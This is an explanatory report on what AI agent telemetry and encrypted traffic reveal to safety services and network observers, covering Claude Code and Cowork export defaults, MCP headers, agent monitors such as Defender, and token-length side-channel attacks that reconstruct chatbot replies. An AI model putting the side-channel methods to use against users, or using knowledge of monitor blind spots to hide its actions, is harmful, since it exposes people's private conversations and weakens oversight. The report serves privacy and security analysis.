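# What metadata from AI agent activity reveals to remote safety services

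## Agents, their records and the parties that see them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a mail program, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. Each pass through the loop leaves records of two kinds. Content is the text or data itself, including prompts, outputs, files, the arguments sent to a tool and the results it returns. Metadata is everything else recorded about the activity, such as which tool ran, when, for how long and with how much data.

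Organisations that use agents can connect them to a remote safety service, a system outside the user's machine that receives agent records in order to detect misuse, intrusion or misbehaviour. Some of those organisations do confidential work and would prefer that the service not read it. How much metadata reveals therefore matters both to them and to privacy researchers, who study what an outsider can learn from the pattern of communication alone (traffic analysis). Records detailed enough to expose a misbehaving agent may also expose what its user is planning.

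### One task from request to answer

Suppose a company lawyer asks an agent to review a draft supply contract. The agent should check a recent change in the law, compare the draft with the company's standard terms and email a summary to a colleague. The task takes one web search, two file reads and one email.

The agent program on the lawyer's machine begins by assembling a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current working folder and, last, the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The program sends the prompt to the model provider, where a server converts it into tokens, numbers that each stand for a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, so the provider can stream the reply, sending each piece as soon as it is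 produced.

A model's reply contains either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The model doesn't run the tool itself, and it makes a large difference who does. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, distinguishes client tools, which run on the customer's side, from server tools, which Anthropic runs. Web search is a server tool, so when the lawyer's agent uses it, the provider performs the search and feeds the results to the model within a single request. The lawyer's machine opens no connection to a search engine, and receives a list of what ran and what came back only afterwards, as part of the response.

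When an agent reads a local file, the file's contents reach the model provider. The model's reply names a file-reading tool and the draft contract, and the agent program opens the contract on the local disk without sending anything over the network. The model cannot continue without the text, so the program adds it to the conversation and sends it to the provider in the next request. The same happens with the standard terms.

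Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, partly to support customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Without a stored history, the provider needs the full conversation each time. Each request is therefore longer than the last, until the conversation approaches the model's limit and Codex replaces the old history with something shorter.

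To send the email, the program passes the recipient and the text to the company's mail service and returns the confirmation to the model. The model streams a short closing message and the loop ends. The task took four requests to the model provider and one to the mail service. If the model had requested both files at once, the task would have taken only three requests to the provider, so the same task can produce different patterns of requests.

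A monitor can sit at several points along this path. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, sends an agent's plan to an external monitoring system before the agent carries it out. The message includes the user's prompt and chat history, the tools with their input values, and identifiers for the agent, the user and the customer organisation. When the monitor is Microsoft Defender, the company's security product, Microsoft also sends it the outputs of earlier steps before each tool call, and Defender allows or blocks the call in real time. In the contract review, Defender would receive the email's recipient and text before the email was sent, and probably the text of both contracts. A monitor can also work from much less, even just tool names and times.

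### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry the sender's and receiver's addresses. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts the data inside the packets between the two ends of a connection. Someone who intercepts the lawyer's traffic cannot read the contract, the model's reply or the name of the tool in the request.

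*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current edition of the standard, notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data, and that an observer can draw conclusions from the length and timing of encrypted packets. Such inference is easiest when only a small set of messages is possible, such as a fixed catalogue of videos, but Rescorla warns that it yields usable information in more complicated cases too. Applications may add padding (meaningless extra bytes) to obscure the lengths. TLS does not add padding automatically, and strong padding uses bandwidth and adds delay.

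Streaming makes the limit matter more for language models than for an ordinary download. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) built a test system whose server sent each piece of text to the user as a separate message as soon as the model produced it. Word lengths and formatting therefore affected the sizes of the encrypted messages, and the model's speed affected the gaps between them. A server that sent the whole answer in one block would have shown only a total size and a total delay.

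The destination is usually visible as well, because the user's machine ordinarily sends the server's name unencrypted when it opens a connection. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) specify an extension that encrypts this name, but they note that it is not sufficient alone. The server's IP address remains visible, and so does the name if the machine looks up that address through an unencrypted query. Where many sites share one address, the extension hides which of them the user reached, but not which company hosts them.

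In the contract review, an observer on the office's internet connection could record a few uploads to a known AI company, most larger than the one before, each followed by a stream of small packets. Near the end, the observer could also record one exchange with a mail service. The observer would not see any text or file names, or any direct sign that a search took place.

### The vantage points

In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) groups possible observers by whether they are on the network, at an intermediary that forwards messages, at a registry where agents look each other up, or at an endpoint that keeps logs. For safety monitoring, it helps to divide the endpoints further, because the model provider, the provider of a single tool and a safety service hold very different records.

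| Party | Example in the contract review | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Network observer | The office's internet provider | Times, sizes and directions of encrypted packets, and usually the destination |
| Relay or gateway | A company server that forwards tool calls | Sender, receiver, time and volume; also tool names, and possibly content, if it decrypts the traffic |
| Tool provider | The mail service | Its own calls in full, here the recipient and the summary, and nothing of the other steps |
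| Model provider | The company that runs the model | The prompt, both files, the search, every tool request and the answer |
| Remote safety service | A security vendor's monitor | Whatever the customer's configuration sends, from tool names to full content |

Gateways can now learn more from the metadata of an agent's tool calls. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The project's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) requires every request to a remote tool to carry two headers, short labels that precede the body of the message. One gives the kind of operation and the other the name of the tool. In the project's example, the headers show a call to a tool named "search", while the search terms stay in the body. The headers are meant to let gateways direct traffic without opening the body. Servers must reject a request whose headers and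 body disagree, which makes the headers fairly trustworthy as records. On an encrypted connection the headers are encrypted too, so a gateway that decrypts the traffic can read them, but an observer further along the line cannot.

Few companies hold the intermediate positions. Dangol crawled the public MCP registry, found 1,424 distinct endpoints and traced each to the network that hosts it. Cloudflare fronted 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together fronted 75%. These figures measure which networks host the servers, not whether anyone analyses their traffic. A host also sees only the traffic that reaches the servers it fronts. Dangol treats the figures as indicative because the registry changes fast and includes experimental entries.

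The names of the services an agent uses can reveal what it is doing, even without the content of its requests. In Dangol's example, an agent looks up a sanctions-screening service, then calls a payment-settlement service and a contract-review service. Anyone who can read those three names would suspect that a cross-border deal is under way, perhaps well before it closes.

### Inferred steps and labelled steps

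Most published measurements of what agent metadata reveals were made from the network observer's position, but most of the policy questions concern the safety service. These two parties start from different data, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing between them.

A network observer has to infer an agent's steps from the timing, size, direction and frequency of packets, the features listed in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The observer may conclude that a burst of packets was probably a file read, though some of these inferences will be wrong. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, a defender using this method needs a capture point on the network path and trained models for each agent and each provider. The result is probabilistic and doesn't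 identify a particular program or user.

Agent software often labels each step before sending it to a safety service. When an agent reads a file, the software reports a file read, with a time and frequently a user's identifier, so the service does not need to infer that the read took place. It remains uncertain whether the software reports every step and what each step meant, since an email to a colleague and an email to a competitor are both reported as one call to the mail tool.

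A safety service can learn everything a network observer can about the order of an agent's steps, and more. But it may not have the exact packet sizes and gaps in a streamed reply, which a network observer records and an activity log may leave out. A finding that packet gaps reveal the topic of a conversation therefore applies to network observers, and to a safety service only if it collects timings that fine.

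Studies also differ in what a network observer can see. In Pouryousef and colleagues' study, the observer sees only times, sizes and directions, not even addresses. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, by Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), the observer sees the sequence of website domains that a research agent visits, which reveals much more about an agent that spends its time browsing. The two studies' results are not directly comparable.

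### How to read the results

Most of these studies train a classifier, a program that sorts each recorded session into one of several categories, and report its accuracy, the share of sessions it sorts correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would be right. Pouryousef and colleagues sorted traffic by the type of prompt behind it, using only the response side, and reached 67.4%. With six types, a guess is right 16.7% of the time, so the classifier did about four times better than chance. With two categories, the same accuracy would be only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Multiples of chance can also mislead, because "six times chance" is 60% with ten equally likely categories and 12% with fifty.

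Recall is the share of real cases that a detector finds. Pouryousef and colleagues mostly report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall for each category, so a large, easy category counts no more than any other. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, equal to 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

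For monitoring, the false positive rate tends to matter most because misuse is rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,010 agent sessions, 10 of them harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones.

- It finds 9 of the 10 harmful sessions.
- It also flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones.
- Of its 109 alerts, 9 are real, which is a precision of about 8% and an F1 score of about 0.15.
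- Its accuracy is 99.0%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

Whether 109 alerts are acceptable depends on the response to them. A person can review 109 sessions in a few days, but automatically blocking them all would interrupt 100 innocent users to stop nine others.

The last thing to check is where the test cases came from. In a closed-world test, every case belongs to a category on which the researchers trained the classifier. Pouryousef and colleagues state that they assume this, and also that the observer can tell exactly where each interaction begins and ends. An open-world test adds cases from outside the trained categories, which the classifier should recognise as belonging to none of them. Real traffic is open-world and consists largely of activity outside the training categories. Earlier research on identifying websites from encrypted traffic found that laboratory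 performance may not carry over to realistic conditions. Dangol's experiments suggest a similar problem for agents. On recorded traffic between real agents, the classifier identified the type of task at six times the chance rate, but this advantage disappeared for workflow shapes absent from its training data.

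## What a safety service receives when content is withheld

"Metadata only" has no single technical meaning. Agent programs differ in which fields they send when content is switched off, and the same company may even treat a path as content in one field and as metadata in another. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of fields for Claude Code, its coding agent.

### Claude Code's export

Claude Code can send records of its activity, called telemetry, to a collecting service through an open standard called OpenTelemetry. The export is off until the customer enables it, and the records go only to a collector the customer chooses. The customer can then forward them to a remote safety service or to its own security information and event management (SIEM) system, which security staff use to search logs and set alerts.

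Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for this export, describes three types of record.

- Metrics are running totals. Claude Code counts sessions, changed lines of code, commits, pull requests, tokens, estimated cost, active time, and decisions on proposed code edits.
- Events describe single occurrences, such as a prompt, a request to the model or a tool call.
- Traces, an optional feature still in beta, arrange model requests and tool calls under the prompt that caused them. They add finer timings, including the delay before the model's first token.

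By default, Claude Code sends metrics every minute and events every five seconds, and it logs a tool's result only after the tool has run. A service that relies on this data will usually receive a record of an action after it has happened. But Microsoft Defender receives each planned tool call from Copilot Studio in time to block it.

Events contain most of what a safety service would use. An event for a model request records the model, the number of input and output tokens, the duration and the estimated cost. An event for a completed tool call records the tool's name, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and the sizes of the input and the result in bytes. If the call failed, the event also includes an error category, such as a missing file, but not the full error message.

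Permission decisions have their own event, which shows whether a call went ahead and whether the user, an automated check or a standing rule decided. The service can tell whether a user approved one action or all future actions of that kind. Standing rules all carry the label "config", which covers company policy, personal settings and tools that count as inherently safe. Anthropic notes that the event does not show which of these applied.

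When a model refuses a request, Anthropic's servers may attach one of four categories to the refusal, including "cyber" and "bio". By default, the event records that the refusal had a category, but it records which one only if the customer has enabled an additional setting.

Nearly every record also contains identifiers for the session and the installation of Claude Code. If the user has signed in with a Claude account, the record also includes account and organisation identifiers and the user's email address. When a company connects through a direct API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, its records contain only the session and installation identifiers, though it can add its own labels, such as a department or cost centre. Events also have a prompt identifier, which links each model request and tool call to the user message that triggered it.

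### What the defaults hide

Claude Code has five settings that add content to the data it sends. With content switched off, it replaces the text of prompts and responses with their lengths. It still sends the names of its built-in tools, such as "Read" and "Edit", but in events it changes the name of any tool from a user-configured MCP server to "mcp_tool". When the agent runs a shell command, a trace gives the name of the first program if it is on a fixed list (git, for example) and "other" if it is not.

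| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of prompts, and of responses too unless the customer switches those off separately |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of responses |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Shell commands, file paths, web addresses, search patterns, and the names of custom tools and servers |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | In traces, the contents of files and the output of tools, up to 60 KB per field by default |
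| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Whole requests and responses, including the conversation history |

The third setting matters most for security work. Anthropic enables it in its example of an export to a SIEM system so that security staff can audit shell commands and calls to outside tools, which means the export contains more than metadata. Anthropic warns that these details can be as sensitive as the session itself, and advises customers to enable the setting only if their collector is approved to hold such material.

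The default redaction is also inconsistent. A skill in Claude Code is a stored set of instructions for a kind of task, and users can write and name their own. According to the reference, the event for starting a skill replaces a user-chosen name with "custom_skill", but the event for each model request made under that skill includes the name in full. A company that checked only the first event might not realise that it was sending out the name of a client after whom a skill was named.

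### Other defaults: OpenTelemetry and Cowork

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for what any AI program should record, so that records from different products use the same names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a requirement level. The kind of operation is required, and so is the AI provider for a model request. The model name given in the response, token counts, server address, tool name and tool description are recommended. Prompts, outputs, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, and the conventions state that software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default.

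The conventions let customers who want content either include it in the telemetry or store it elsewhere and reference it in the record. They recommend separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data, because a company can then control access to the records and the content separately.

Some fields outside the opt-in group are free text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for the agent's name and description whenever the application provides them. Its examples are harmless, such as "Math Tutor" and "Helps with math problems". But if a company described an agent as "Prepares our bid for the Harbour Road tender", that description could appear in the record of every run, even with all content capture switched off.

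The conventions are also unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release as of August 21. Products described as compatible may therefore follow different versions. Claude Code mostly uses its own field names and hides some tool names that the conventions recommend recording.

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows why a customer should check defaults as well as settings. In deployments that use Anthropic accounts, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata if the customer has not set the content option. Anthropic warns in the current edition of its *Monitoring* page for Cowork that some older versions also send prompts, responses and tool details. An earlier edition describes the default as metadata only, without this exception.

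The option is set on each user's device, so a company whose staff run different app versions could receive metadata from most of them and full prompts from a few. To prevent this, an administrator has to explicitly set the option to an empty list, which works on every version that supports the option. Leaving the value blank has the same effect as not setting it.

Even when the list is empty, Cowork sends the paths of the folders that a user connects to a task and, if there is an Anthropic account, the user's email address. Anthropic advises customers to filter these two fields at the collector if they are sensitive.

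### Where metadata shades into content

Many items fit the definitions of both metadata and content. A file path, for example, is an address, but it is also an argument that the agent passes to the file-reading tool.

| Item | Why it could be metadata | Why it could be content |
|---|---|---|
| A tool name, such as "screen_sanctions" | A developer chose it in advance, and it is the same on every call | It states what the user is doing |
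| The name of a connected server | The software needs it to direct the call | A company may name a server after a client or a project |
| A file path | It gives a location and none of the file's text | People write folder names, and often put clients and projects in them |
| A domain name | The network uses it to find the right machine | The domain of a specialised site gives away the subject |
| The length of a prompt | It is a number and contains no words | It comes from measuring the text, and a very long prompt probably includes a pasted document |
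| A clinic's coordinates in a weather request | They are location data, which telephone companies log as metadata | They are a tool argument, and they can disclose a medical visit |

Some tool names reveal much more than others. "Read" fits almost any task, while the three service names in Dangol's example were enough to suggest a cross-border deal. Claude Code hides the names of user-configured tools, which are the most likely to expose a confidential project. Those names would probably also be the most useful to a safety service, because companies often connect their mail, payment and customer systems as user-configured tools.

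In its model-request events, Claude Code gives the full names of servers from the official registry but replaces the names of user-configured servers with "custom". The service would therefore see the name of a public server that an agent used for patent searches, but only "custom" if the agent used a company's private server. For plugins, which are add-on packages that can include servers, Claude Code sends a fixed code computed from the plugin's name and the marketplace it came from. The service can then see that two employees use the same plugin without learning what it is.

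Anthropic classifies paths in ways that are hard to reconcile. When Claude Code reads a file, Anthropic treats the file's path as a tool detail and leaves it out of the record by default. But it treats the path of a folder that the user selected in the desktop app as metadata, in both Claude Code's events and Cowork's. The folder path is usually shorter, but "Clients/Northwind/Acquisition" is just as revealing without a file name after it.

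When an agent fetches a web page from the user's machine, a network observer such as the company's internet provider can usually see the domain. Claude Code treats the page's address as a tool argument, so by default a safety service receives only the tool's name, the timing and the sizes, not the domain.

*Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent running entirely on a local machine for the weather at the doctor's office. The agent sends the exact coordinates to an outside weather service. The paper also reports that most tool calls from a prototype smart-home agent disclosed personal or sensitive information in the request alone. This testing was preliminary and covered a single prototype, so the result may not hold for other agents. The work was presented in a five-minute talk, and the abstract gives no exact rate.

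Regardless of that figure, withholding content from a safety service doesn't withhold it from the companies that run the tools. A weather service, for example, cannot answer without a location, so it receives that argument whatever the customer's telemetry settings are.

Sensitivity depends on a field's value, so no rule based on the type of field will correctly separate sensitive metadata from harmless metadata. "Documents" and "Northwind acquisition" are both folder names, but only the second could reveal a business deal. A customer who wants to send only harmless metadata has to check the values in every field, including the fields that the vendor calls metadata.

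### A record with the content removed

The contract review described earlier might leave the following record. The record is invented, but Claude Code exports its fields by default. The company has filtered out the user's email address, and the record omits the model requests for brevity.

*Session 7f3a, installation 91c4, organisation 20be, prompt d58e*

| Time | Event | Tool | Decided by | Duration | Size |
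|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Prompt | | | | 212 characters |
| 14:02:19 | Tool result | WebSearch | Standing rule | 4.1 s | 96 bytes in, 18 KB out |
| 14:02:31 | Tool result | Read | Standing rule | 0.02 s | 110 bytes in, 64 KB out |
| 14:02:32 | Tool result | Read | Standing rule | 0.02 s | 104 bytes in, 41 KB out |
| 14:03:40 | Tool result | mcp_tool | User, once | 1.3 s | 2.9 KB in, 0.2 KB out |
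| 14:03:52 | Response | | | | 340 characters |

The service can read some facts directly from the metadata. Someone using this installation entered a short prompt, and within two minutes the agent had searched the web, made two file reads and sent 2.9 KB to a tool from a user-configured server. The user personally approved the last call, and standing rules allowed the others.

The service can only guess at almost everything about the purpose of the work. The last tool's large input and small reply suggest that it sent or saved something, perhaps an email or a note in a project tracker. The 2.9 KB may not have left the user's machine, because an MCP server can run locally. Claude Code logs a separate event when it connects to a server, and the connection type in that event might show whether the data left the machine.

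The table does not show that the files were contracts, that the search concerned the law or that the user is a lawyer. An employee could produce the same six rows by summarising two confidential files for a competitor or by comparing two hotel brochures for a staff outing. Researchers have measured how often a classifier can identify the type of task from such patterns, but a reader with only this record has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

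Filtering out the email address removes the user's name from a session, but the installation identifier still links that session to others. Claude Code generates this identifier at random when it first runs and keeps it from then on. The identifier contains no personal information, and Anthropic describes it as anonymous, but it is the same in every session from that installation. Suppose that installation 91c4 appears in 30 other sessions, and that one of them dates from before the company began to filter email addresses. The safety service can use the email address in that session to put a name to all 31.

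The service may also be able to identify a person in other ways. A department label may be enough if the department has only two people. If staff sign in through Anthropic's gateway for companies, the user identifier comes from the company's own sign-in system, and each record lists the user's groups. In products built on Claude Code's software kit, the standard identifiers point to the developer's account instead of the customer who made the request. Anthropic explains how developers can attach the customer's identity to each request, which turns the events into an audit trail for each person.

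The prompt identifier similarly links records within a session. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* tells administrators that they can use it to reconstruct everything Claude did in response to one input, which is the main attraction of such records for an investigator.

Some identifiers in the metadata can be used to find the withheld content. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's machine, and its events carry message, request and tool-call identifiers that match entries in that transcript. Anyone who has both can match the metadata to the text, although Anthropic warns that the transcript's format can change with any release. A safety service that sees something worrying in a record could therefore ask the customer to open a particular message. Content stays hidden from someone reading the records only as long as they have no access to the transcripts.

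## Packet sizes, from web pages to token lengths

TLS leaves the length of a message visible because it encrypts the message byte by byte, then adds a short, fixed-size tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Without padding, a reply that is 3,600 bytes longer than another before encryption is still about 3,600 bytes longer afterwards.

While TLS 1.3, the current version, was still a draft, Ford warned in *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future* that it offered little protection against analysis of lengths and timings. The finished standard calls for padding during the opening exchange of a connection, when lengths could reveal who the parties are, as Rescorla notes. It leaves any later padding up to the application.

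### Passwords, menus and phone calls

The length of an encrypted message reveals the most to an observer who already knows roughly what the message contains. Login requests, for example, are nearly identical across users except for the username and password. In 2015 a security researcher pointed out that the size of an encrypted login request could therefore reveal the length of the password. This became known as the bicycle attack, because a bicycle is still recognizable when it is gift-wrapped.

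In 2010 Shuo Chen and colleagues studied web applications for health, tax, investment and search. Each choice a user made triggered a small exchange with the server, and the exchanges often differed enough in size to tell the choices apart. The researchers could infer a user's illnesses and family income from the encrypted traffic alone.

Encrypted voice calls had a similar weakness. Some internet phone software compressed speech using more data for some sounds than for others, and encryption didn't hide those differences. In 2008 Charles Wright and colleagues searched encrypted calls for chosen phrases. Their accuracy averaged about 50% and was above 90% for some phrases.

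*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 system that used packets and their timing to infer what people typed into a search engine with autocomplete. The website sent a packet for every character, so the packets followed the rhythm of the user's typing. The system inferred whole queries of 7 to 12 words, though with roughly four errors for every ten characters.

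### Website fingerprinting and the realism problem

Website fingerprinting applies the same idea to whole pages. A web page consists of many files of different sizes, so loading it produces a fairly repeatable series of packets. Researchers record many visits to each page on a list, train a classifier on the recordings and test whether it can identify the page from a new recording.

The IETF's *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020), a draft survey from the body that publishes internet standards, lists research that applied similar methods beyond ordinary browsing, to Netflix videos, social media and encrypted lookups of website names.

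Much of this research concerned Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide which site a user is visiting. In laboratory tests, classifiers often identified the right site more than 90% of the time. In 2014 Marc Juarez and colleagues examined the assumptions behind such figures and found that accuracy fell when the pages had changed since training, when the user had several tabs open, and when the user's browser version differed from the one used in training. The pages an observer cares about are also a tiny share of all browsing, so a classifier produces many false alarms, as does a monitor looking for rare misuse.

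This criticism applies most strongly to an observer who wants to classify everyone's browsing. It is much easier to check whether a particular person visited one of five sites. The same distinction matters for language models, where an observer may already know which application a person uses and what it is for.

### One token per packet

Before language models, an observer typically had one length for each file, click or keystroke. A streamed reply can expose a length for nearly every word. If the server sends each token in its own packet, without padding or compression, then for plain English text:

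packet size = fixed overhead + number of characters in the token

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from a reply about Portugal. The packet carrying "Port" was 95 bytes long and the packet carrying "ug" was 93. Each packet had 91 bytes of overhead, and subtracting that gives the token lengths, four and two characters. Some other services sent the whole reply so far with every new token, so each message grew by the length of the new token.

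In one of Weiss and colleagues' examples, a user asks about a rash and the assistant replies, "I need more details about your rash." Most tokens include the space before the word, so "need" counts as five characters. The table shows the token lengths an observer would see, followed by the real sentence and two others that fit those lengths equally well.

| Characters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
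|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
| Near miss | I | need | some | details | about | your | rash | . |
| Unrelated | I | sent | that | message | after | they | left | . |

The lengths rule out the vast majority of English sentences, including every sentence with a different number of tokens, but they can't distinguish between these three. Weiss and colleagues illustrate the remaining uncertainty with the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first blank takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. They count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which gives 880 × 905 = 796,400 ways to fill the two blanks (the paper prints 795,600), and a whole paragraph has far more possible wordings.

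To choose between the candidates, an observer needs to know which sentences are likely. This is easier with AI assistants because they write in a recognisable style and reuse the same openings. For example, an assistant is much more likely to ask about a rash than to announce that it sent a message after some people left.

### How much of the text Weiss and colleagues recovered

Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess text from its sequence of token lengths. They trained it on about 550,000 of GPT-4's replies to general questions and tested it on 10,000 others, after removing test prompts that closely matched a training prompt.

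They scored each guess from −1 to 1 by how similar its meaning was to that of the real text. A score above 0.5 counted as inferring the topic, and a score above 0.9 as an accurate reconstruction. To justify the lower threshold, they asked 100 people to judge 50 pairs of real and reconstructed sentences. Most participants thought a guess scoring above about 0.5 captured the content or topic of the original.

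| Part of the reply | Topic inferred | Accurately reconstructed | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment, roughly a sentence | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| Whole reply | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The 27% and 53% figures come from the opening segments of an assistant's responses, though the paper's abstract gives them as shares of the responses themselves. The opening matters because it often states the subject. It is also the easiest part to guess, since it contains more of the assistant's stock phrases than the rest of the reply. Many news reports and Cloudflare's post quote slightly higher figures, 29% and 55%, from a March 2024 preprint.

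"Topic inferred" is a generous measure. It counted a guess about alcohol's effect on sleep as a success when the real sentence was about alcohol's effect on the liver. It also counted a guess that recommended foods for weight loss when the real sentence recommended foods for mental focus. In the first case, an observer would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health, which is sensitive, but would have been wrong about the particular worry.

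Most of the success came from training on the assistant's own replies. The same kind of model, trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, inferred the topic of only 5% of opening segments. GPT-4 itself, given the lengths and an explanation of the task, did so for 0.07%.

The model's success rate on opening segments also fell, from 53% to 28%, when prompts covered topics outside the original collection. Critics had found the same weakness in website fingerprinting, but 28% is still a serious leak for a method that uses only lengths.

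The researchers then tested their model on real network traffic from four services. When the services sent tokens separately, the model inferred the topic of 38% of opening segments from ChatGPT in a browser, 53% from OpenAI's marketplace of custom assistants and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, even though it had trained only on GPT-4's replies. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which other software uses to reach OpenAI's models and which sent tokens in pairs.

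At busy times, the services sometimes grouped several tokens into one message. Grouping made little difference for ChatGPT, where the rate of inferring a response's subject fell to 36%. For Copilot, that rate fell to 30% and the share of accurate reconstructions fell from 17% to 6%, so grouping hid the exact wording of Copilot's responses better than their subject.

Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' own examples, but accuracy varied greatly when it tried other replies and models. It also pointed out that an observer cannot check a guess against the real text, and so cannot tell whether a fluent, plausible sentence is exactly right or matches only in its conjunctions.

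### Which services leaked and what they changed

The preprint lists 16 services and marks 11 as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, Notion's assistant and Cloudflare's Workers AI. It marks three more, including Perplexity and Quora's Poe, as possibly vulnerable, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot as not vulnerable.

Weiss and colleagues began contacting the companies around February 1, 2024, and published on March 14. They report that most of the companies acknowledged the problem and patched their systems within the first month. By their account, Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. The researchers also checked whether the fixes worked at the companies that replied.

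Cloudflare fixed the leak by adding a field of random length to every message, so that packet size no longer matched token length. It did this for the models it runs itself and for AI Gateway, which relays requests to other companies' models. Customers did not have to change anything. Cloudflare said it had seen no malicious use of the leak, only the researchers' tests.

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025, OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own chatbots all grouped and padded their text before sending it. OpenAI had switched its API from fixed pairs to groups of varying size, which Weiss and colleagues' method could not handle.

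### NetEcho: applications built on other companies' models

These fixes protect only the connection a company applies them to. Suppose a software firm offers lawyers a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's API. OpenAI may group or pad the text on its way to the firm's server. The firm's server then unpacks the text and streams it to the lawyer's browser, often one token at a time, which exposes the original lengths to an observer near the lawyer.

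Zhang and colleagues surveyed how companies deploy language models and described seven common arrangements. Only one, the large vendors' own chatbots, had full protection, while the other six, including APIs and chatbots built on another company's model, still leaked information. Few application builders add padding themselves, because popular chatbot-building software does not support it and changing the message format can break other programs.

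The researchers tested one example of each of the six arrangements. They used medical questions based on a standard questionnaire and legal questions based on contract clauses. Each collection had ten topics, such as diseases or kinds of clause, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. Their classifier named the correct topic 73% to 98% of the time. It did best on DeepSeek's own chatbot and worst on the API for OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

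The inputs included both lengths and the bursts in which tokens arrived. For GPT-4o, using the bursts alone was no better than guessing, so the lengths must have supplied nearly all the information. In other cases the bursts helped, partly because of techniques that providers use to speed up generation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) also identifies these techniques as a source of timing differences.

NetEcho, the researchers' system, tries to recover the whole conversation, including the user's prompt, rather than just its topic. The paper reports that NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, and that 95% of attempts succeeded.

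The 70% is an average of similarity scores that compare the recovered and real text by characters, words and meaning, not the share of words recovered correctly. NetEcho starts from a collection of sample conversations on the same subjects as the target and picks those whose traffic most resembles the target's. The samples in these collections were already similar to the target. The table averages the paper's three scores across the six deployments.

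| Text | Samples picked at the start | Final recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical replies | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal replies | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

The medical prompts all followed the same questionnaire, so almost any two would look alike, and NetEcho raised the score only about three points above that of the samples it started from. The legal replies are better evidence of a leak, because the score rose by about 20 points and the recovered text was often close to the original wording.

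An attempt counted as successful if the combined similarity of prompt and reply reached 50%. The initial medical samples already averaged about 69%. A 95% success rate by this measure can therefore include attempts that get the details of a patient's symptoms wrong.

The researchers also ran a harder test with legal questions on 100 topics of very unequal size. The classifier named the right topic 92% of the time for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model and 80% of the time for the API. This is stronger evidence than the ten-topic test, because a guess would rarely be right and real users also ask about some subjects far more than others. But every conversation was a legal question of a kind the researchers had collected in advance. For the 5% of conversations least like anything in the collection, the recovered text scored about 50% on average.

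NetEcho also weakens Cloudflare's point that an observer cannot check a guess. Its confidence scores were noticeably lower when it picked the wrong topic, so an observer could discard some bad guesses. But the scores don't show whether a particular name or number in the recovered text is correct.

Only three of the six targets were vendors' live services: DeepSeek's chatbot, DeepSeek's API and the GPT-4o API. The researchers built the fourth, a chatbot on an OpenAI model, and simulated the last two with a model on their own machines. The paper's description of this set-up contradicts its discussion section, which says that all the experiments ran on live commercial services. The main test covered only 100 conversations for each target and subject, and recovery became less accurate as replies grew longer.

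The observer in these tests also has the advantages of knowing which model the application runs on and being able to use the same application to collect samples. This is realistic for a colleague who uses the same legal chatbot, but much less so for an internet provider watching thousands of customers with unknown interests.

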